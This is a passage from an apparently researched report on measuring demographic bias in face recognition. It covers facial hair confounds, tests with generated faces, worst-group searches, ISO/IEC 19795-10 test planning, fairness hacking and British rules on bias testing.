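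If beards cause the sex gap in false matches, the gap should be small where few men have beards. *Logical Consistency and Greater Descriptive Power for Facial Hair Attribute Learning* (2023) found that the men were clean-shaven in over 75% of its photographs of Asian men. In the Asian celebrity collection, women's FMR was close to men's. NIST also found a much smaller gap among young Chinese people than among older Indians. These patterns are suggestive, but the groups differ in many ways besides beards.

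### How beards can reverse a racial gap

Beards also affect comparisons between men of different races. Ozturk, Wu and Bowyer (2024), in *Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced*, sorted pairs of MORPH photographs by whether the men had facial hair. For a network trained on about 500,000 images, the separation between mated and non-mated scores was:

| D-prime | Black men | White men |
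|---|---|---|
| Both photographs clean-shaven | 6.20 | 6.86 |
| One clean-shaven, one with facial hair | 6.29 | 6.11 |
| Both with facial hair | 7.10 | 6.82 |

The network was better at telling White men apart when both photographs showed clean-shaven faces, and better at telling Black men apart otherwise. A network trained on 12 million images showed the same pattern. Two tests of the same software could therefore give opposite results about which race it works better for if one test used photographs of men from a workplace that bans beards.

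Ozturk and colleagues tried to remove the effect of facial hair by changing the training data. They found 5,000 men with at least 12 clean-shaven and 12 bearded photographs each and trained networks on different mixtures. Even an equal mixture left differences between the three kinds of pair (both clean-shaven, both bearded, and one of each). However, they did not report error rates at a shared threshold, where a group with better separation between same-person and different-person scores can still have more false matches if all its scores are higher.

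Statistical adjustment cannot easily separate the effects of sex and facial hair in ordinary photographs. *Explaining Bias in Deep Face Recognition via Image Characteristics* (Atzori, Fenu and Marras, 2022) tested whether 20 characteristics, including sex, facial hair, glasses and blur, predicted each person's error rates. People with make-up tended to have more false matches and people with facial hair fewer. But when a regression held the other characteristics constant, facial hair had no significant effect, while smiles and glasses did. Nearly everyone with a beard is a man, so the regression had few cases that could separate the effect of facial hair from that of sex. Atzori and colleagues concede that sex could be the main cause and hair a side effect, or the reverse.

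Most of these studies also relied on software to label hair and make-up. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* presents a dataset with more than 10,000 images of nearly 2,000 people from over 80 countries and areas. The people reported their own ancestry, and *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* describes pixel-level annotations, which could replace some of the software labels. The dataset is still small for studying combined groups, since dividing it into 30 groups by ancestry, sex and hairstyle would leave an average of about 67 people in each.

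### Changing one attribute at a time

Generated faces offer a way round the problem, because a researcher can change one attribute and try to leave the rest alone. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, did this as follows:

1. They generated 1,000 random faces and kept 100 that looked realistic and differed from one another.
2. They turned each into six versions: a Black, a White and an East Asian woman, and a man of each race. Each of the 600 versions counted as a separate person.
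3. They varied the pose, lighting, age and expression of each version, one at a time, which gave 10,200 images.
4. They formed 12,000 mated pairs from images of the same invented person, and 36,000 non-mated pairs from different people of the same race and sex.
5. Nine human judges rated each pair. The researchers dropped the two highest and two lowest ratings and used the average of the rest to decide whether the pair counted as one person.

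All three networks tested made the fewest errors on White faces, but the other results depended on whether pose, age or lighting varied. When pose varied, one network did much worse on Black women than on any other group. When age varied, all three did worst on Black men. When lighting varied, results were fairly even, except that one network did worse on Black and East Asian women. Differences by sex were inconsistent.

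Each race and sex had the same poses and lighting, so differences in photography cannot explain these results, but differences in the faces might. The researchers acknowledge that changing one attribute can accidentally alter others, so changing a face from White to Black might also change its hairstyle. They found similar trends after removing the hair from the images, which makes hair an unlikely cause. The generator could also have made Black faces less varied than White ones, but the human judges saw no difference between groups in how alike the pairs looked.

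The test is smaller than its number of pairs suggests. Each combination of race and sex has only 100 generated people, all derived from the same 100 starting faces. A generated person has no true identity, so a "false match" here means that the software disagreed with the judges.

Tests with generated faces give differing results for sex. *Designing and Generating Diverse, Equitable Face Image Datasets for Face Verification Tasks* (2025) found that two networks, one of them ArcFace, did worse on female faces than on male or non-binary ones. Its faces come from a different generator and design, so what counts as a female face may differ too.

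### Searching for the worst combination

The studies so far began with a suspected cause. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, instead search many combinations of demographic group and image condition for the one with the worst results. Their method has five steps:

1. Calculate accuracy for each demographic group.
2. Calculate it for each image condition. For two of the three datasets, these are brightness and sharpness, each divided into low, medium and high. For the third, CelebA, they include blur, glasses, hats, make-up and facial hair.
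3. Calculate it for every combination of the two that has enough images.
4. Rank the combinations by how far their accuracy falls below the overall figure.
5. Retrain the model in a way meant to help the worst groups, and repeat the audit with the same group definitions.

They applied this to software that guesses a person's sex, not to face recognition. The table gives the accuracy of two networks.

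| Network and dataset | Overall | Worst single image condition | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, FairFace | 92.8% | 83.4% (low sharpness) | 71.7% |
| ResNet-50, UTKFace | 92.3% | 86.6% (high brightness) | 65.9% |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 98.9% | 89.3% (blur) | 91.4% |
| ViT-B/16, FairFace | 93.0% | 87.9% (low sharpness) | 71.4% |
| ViT-B/16, UTKFace | 93.7% | 90.7% (high brightness) | 74.2% |
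| ViT-B/16, CelebA | 98.7% | 92.8% (glasses) | 90.6% |

The third row shows that the search can miss the worst group. If accuracy on blurry photographs is 89.3%, at least one demographic group must have an accuracy of 89.3% or less on those photographs, yet the worst combination listed has 91.4%. Either the minimum group size excluded the worst groups, or the search did not combine blur with the demographic groups.

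Aslam and colleagues do not report the minimum group size, the size of the worst groups or any confidence intervals. The smallest group that could give the 65.91% accuracy on UTKFace has 44 images, with 29 correct. Its Wilson interval would run from 51% to 78%. At the overall error rate, a group that size would have three or four errors on average, not 15, so the weakness is probably real even after a search through hundreds of groups. But the search tends to pick groups whose measured accuracy was also lowered by chance, so their true accuracy is probably somewhat higher than measured.

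A test on new photographs would show how much higher, but Aslam and colleagues don't report one. Their repeat audit only tests whether a retrained model does better on the same groups. In the UTKFace test, one training method, Group DRO, reduced the gap between overall and worst-group accuracy from 26.4 points to 16.7. Nearly 3 points of that reduction came from a fall in overall accuracy. If the worst group was the same 44 images both times, the rest of the reduction amounts to three more correct answers.

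### Whether an explained gap is still a bias

Albiero and Bowyer conclude that face recognition is less accurate for women largely because of biology and hairstyles, and not because of the software or its training data. Albiero, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some people consider the technology sexist whenever its accuracy is unequal, while others don't if social conventions and biology produce the gap. They add that developers should aim for more equal accuracy either way.

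Both views are consistent with the same numbers. Suppose a border gate rejects 1% of travellers whose faces are fully visible and 5% of those whose hair covers part of the face, regardless of sex. If hair partly covers the faces of 60% of the women and 10% of the men, the gate rejects 3.4% of women and 1.4% of men. After adjusting for hair, the gap between women and men is zero, but a woman is still more than twice as likely as a man to have to queue for an officer.

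The adjusted figure is more useful for finding a remedy. A developer who knew only that women fared worse might add more women to the training data, but the network trained on equal numbers of women and men still had a sex gap. The unadjusted figure also depends on how people in the test wore their hair, so it may not apply at a gate where staff ask travellers to tie it back.

Whether a tester should adjust for a factor also depends on who controls it. The operator chooses the lights and the camera, but not travellers' hairstyles. If poor lighting causes more failures among people with dark skin, adjusting for image quality would hide a problem that the operator could fix.

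| Partition | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Sex alone | How often does the system fail women and men as they appeared in the test? |
| Hairstyle or image quality alone | Which kinds of photograph cause errors? |
| Sex by hairstyle or image quality | Do women and men fare equally in similar photographs? |
| Generated faces with one attribute changed | Does that attribute affect the scores when the others stay nearly constant? |
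| Every combination of group and condition | Which groups need a follow-up test? |

If men have fewer false matches because of their beards, removing bearded men from the test narrows the gap between men and women mainly by raising men's false match rate. Even if this explanation is correct, women's risk of a false match stays about the same, and an operator who wants to lower that risk still needs a stricter threshold or better software.

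## Rules for choosing and reporting groups

Different ways of grouping people measure different disparities, so a tester who has seen the results can choose the grouping that gives the most convenient one. Rules can make this harder by requiring testers to name their groups in advance or to publish enough detail for others to regroup the results.

### The test plan in ISO/IEC 19795-10

ISO/IEC's *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (2024), the international standard numbered 19795-10, requires a written plan before the test starts. Among other things, the plan has to state:

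- which attributes and groups the tester will compare, and how the tester will find out who belongs to which group
- which error rates and which measure of difference the tester will use
- how large a difference matters
- how many people the test needs, and how the tester will choose people for mated and non-mated comparisons
- what risk the tester accepts of a false alarm, and of missing a real difference.

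These items constrain one another. For example, if a test needs 2,300 people in each group, 12,000 volunteers are enough for five groups, but anyone who read a plan for 50 groups would see that the test was too small.

The standard recommends but does not require that the plan name the statistical tests. This is a weakness because, as with Idemia's software, the choice of test can determine whether a gap counts as significant.

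ISO/IEC also advises testers not to assign people to groups using the photographs that the software will compare. A distorting lens could change both the apparent shape of someone's eyelids and their similarity score, creating a link between eyelid shape and errors that is due only to the lens. Testers who have no other source of labels must document this possible effect. They must take each person's sex from DNA or from the person's own statement, which is easier with volunteers than with archives where an official recorded it.

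The planning rules do not specify which groups to compare. The standard defines intersectional groups, but a plan that compared only women with men could still include everything on the list above. ISO/IEC has listed the standard for revision since January 2025.

### Who chooses the groups, why and with what data

*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) sets out the choices behind any test that reports results by group, with face recognition as its main example. The first is the test's purpose, which can be confirmatory or exploratory. In a confirmatory test, evaluators have to state their hypotheses in advance, include enough people in every group and account for everything else that affects errors. An exploratory test has looser requirements, but it can only suggest where a problem might be. Barocas and colleagues regard most well-known tests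 as exploratory because confirmatory ones are so hard to design.

The next choice is who runs the test. Outsiders are more credible, but they usually have less money and can only feed the system inputs and look at its outputs. Developers know their system and can test it before release, but they often keep the results to themselves. The two groups sometimes overlap. *Gender Shades*, for example, tested software from a company that employed one of its two authors.

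Barocas and colleagues recommend reporting results for both single attributes and combinations of them. They concede that a confirmatory test needs groups of roughly equal size with plenty of data in each, which is realistic only for a few groups. Many testers therefore begin with groups that are already disadvantaged, because errors there can add to existing injustice, though the software may perform worse on other groups.

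The data limit the choice further:

| Source of data | Main advantage | Main problem for comparing groups |
|---|---|---|
| Existing dataset | Quick and cheap | Often has few people from small groups, and no labels |
| Photographs from the web | The tester can look for particular groups | Someone usually has to guess the labels, and nobody has asked the people |
| Records from the system in use | Match real conditions | Some groups may be too small |
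| New volunteers | People can describe themselves, and the tester controls the conditions | Slow and expensive |

Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of parliamentarians because women with darker skin made up only 7.4% of one existing dataset and 4.4% of another.

Comparisons between groups also depend on the assumption that everything else is equal, which Kotwal and Marcel say researchers rarely state. A tester can hold other factors constant, for instance by excluding people who wear glasses, but would then miss any extra difficulty that glasses cause for women. Testing people with and without glasses avoids this but requires more people. Using only photographs in which the software found a face can also bias the comparison, because people whose faces it never found are left out of their group's error rate.

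### One test, six partitions

In this invented test, 6,000 people each try once to match their own photograph, with 500 people in each of 12 cells:

| False non-matches out of 500 | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 4 | 6 |
| Asian men | 8 | 12 |
| Black women | 10 | 26 |
| Black men | 8 | 16 |
| White women | 8 | 12 |
| White men | 10 | 12 |

A buyer will accept a worst-to-best ratio of up to 1.5 but has not said which groups to compare. The seller has at least six reasonable options:

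| Partition | Highest FNMR | Lowest FNMR | Ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women, 2.2% | Men, 2.2% | 1.0 | Pass |
| White people and everyone else | Everyone else, 2.25% | White, 2.1% | 1.07 | Pass |
| Age | Older, 2.8% | Younger, 1.6% | 1.75 | Fail |
| Ethnicity | Black, 3.0% | Asian, 1.5% | 2.0 | Fail |
| Ethnicity by sex | Black women, 3.6% | Asian women, 1.0% | 3.6 | Fail |
| Ethnicity by sex by age | Older Black women, 5.2% | Younger Asian women, 0.8% | 6.5 | Fail |

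The seller publishes only the comparison by sex and truthfully reports that the software fails women and men equally often. Comparing White people with everyone else would also have hidden the differences between racial groups, because the low failure rate for Asian people offsets the high rate for Black people. Either choice is easy to defend, since both give large groups and precise rates.

The four failures are unlikely to be due to chance. If the true rates were equal, the worst and best of the 12 cells would differ by about 2.1 points on average, but they differ by 4.4. In the other three failing partitions, the gap is also more than twice the average expected by chance.

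### Fairness hacking

In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) use the title term for adding or dropping attributes, or switching between fairness measures, until a system looks fair. The term is modeled on p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. A company testing its own product usually wants a result that is not significant, while a critic may want the largest gap available. In the invented test, a critic could quote the ratio of 6.5 and leave out the equal results by sex.

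To show how easily accuracy gaps appear by chance, Meding and Hagendorff simulated 100 people and an algorithm that was right 75% of the time for everyone. They gave each person 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes, each of which split the people into two groups of about 50. About 50 of these attributes should show a gap of more than 17 points by chance, and the largest gap should be nearly 30 points.

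They recommend widening confidence intervals to account for the number of attributes tested. But this correction can hide a gap, as their analysis of a US medical survey shows. A model's error rate differed by 6.4 points between racial groups, with an uncorrected 95% interval of 2.7 to 10.1 points. After a Bonferroni correction for all 134 yes-or-no attributes in the survey, the interval was −0.4 to 13.1, so the gap was no longer significant. (The paper's text describes the gap as still significant, but its table shows otherwise.) These figures imply that the gap would remain significant after a correction for up to about 70 comparisons. A company could therefore make the gap statistically insignificant by testing dozens of attributes that nobody had asked about. The correction is trustworthy only if someone fixes the list of attributes before testing.

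Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, propose a different defence, which they borrow from psychology and call multiverse analysis:

1. List every choice in the evaluation and the options for each.
2. Combine the options in every possible way.
3. Calculate the fairness score for each combination.
4. Examine the whole spread of scores, and find out which choices change them most.

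One study measured how much the choice of groups and test set changes the bias scores of models that predict who has public health insurance in the United States. The score is the largest gap between any two racial groups in either the true positive or the false positive rate, from 0 (equal rates) to 1. The evaluator could keep the racial groups separate or merge all but the largest, include or exclude certain groups, and test on any of seven sets of people, which gave 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 ways to score each model. For 94.5% of the 61,440 models, the highest and lowest scores were at least 0.9 apart. One model with a typical spread scored 0.64 when the evaluation kept all the groups separate and included everyone, and 0 under the most favourable method.

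That spread probably overstates how much an honest tester's choice matters. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data, and a group with two or three people can easily have a rate of 0% or 100% by chance. Some of the 28 methods are also less sensible than others. Simson and colleagues strongly discourage leaving groups out and included that option partly to show the damage it does. Still, merging groups can never raise this score, by the same proof as for false non-match rates, so a seller always has a motive to merge.

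### Safeguards and their costs

Fixing the groups in advance stops testers from choosing them after seeing the results. But the seller in the invented test could still have committed to comparing women and men from the start if internal trials had shown that they fared equally. The buyer or a regulator therefore needs to choose or at least approve the groups. A fixed list can also miss an unexpected problem. For example, a plan that covered only race and sex would not have revealed the lower accuracy for people with monolid eyes. Meding and Hagendorff would allow unplanned comparisons as long as the tester labels them exploratory.

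There are too many possible partitions to report them all. Twelve cells can be merged into groups in 4,213,597 ways. Even a sensible selection can overwhelm the reader, as NIST's charts did in 2019.

Publishing the count in every cell achieves much the same in far less space. With the 12 counts in the invented test and the number of attempts, anyone can work out the results for all six partitions and for the other four million possible ones. False matches need a larger table because pairs from different cells matter too. Twelve cells give 12 kinds of pair within a cell and 66 between cells, or 78 in all. Confidence intervals should accompany the counts.

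Reporting results for very small groups can reveal how the system performed on individuals. If a group contains only one person and the system failed on her, anyone who knows that she took part can learn of the failure. If the tester hides small groups to prevent this, the results omit the smallest groups.

A tester who finds a group by searching for the worst results needs to confirm the finding on new data. The tester could set aside half the sample for this, but in the invented test that would leave 250 people in each cell and make the standard errors about 41% larger. Recruiting more people avoids this loss but means focusing the work on that group. If older women of one ethnic group are 0.25% of the population, a random sample would need 200,000 people to include 500 of them. In a city where 5,000 such women live, a tester who went to the community directly would need one in ten to take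 part.

Barocas and colleagues report the objection that asking already disadvantaged people to supply more of the data is unjust. Testers can pay volunteers and ask for their consent, which is rarely possible with photographs from the web. But some people may not want the test to happen at all, because a dataset that records their group could be used against them or because they see face recognition as a threat however well it works.

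### British rules on testing for bias

According to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page, algorithms that the Home Office funds or buys for the police must be independently tested for bias. Forces that buy their own algorithms must make sure they do not have "unacceptable levels of bias".

In November 2026 the Home Office announced that it would make clear that any technology used by law enforcement needs rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, gender or race. The US Food and Drug Administration already requires drug companies to report clinical trial results by the same three attributes, according to Barocas and colleagues. The Home Office announcement does not mention combinations of attributes, thresholds or the size of an acceptable gap. Separate tables for age, gender and race would satisfy its wording. In the invented test, those tables would show the gaps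 by age and by race, but not that older Black women fared worst.

The same announcement describes a new algorithm for police database searches, presumably Idemia's, as "without bias". The claim includes neither a threshold nor any groups, so nobody could check it without the National Physical Laboratory's report.

The details may come later. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says that the planned watchdog will have powers to enforce standards. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) but asked how national technical standards would emerge. When he published the statement on 17 November, the government had not yet put the bill before Parliament.

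Ministers could adopt the international standard's test plan, but they would still have to specify the groups and the largest acceptable gap between them. The British edition, BSI's *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (2024), states that compliance does not give immunity from legal obligations. A police force could therefore follow the test plan fully and still lose a discrimination case over a group that the plan left out.
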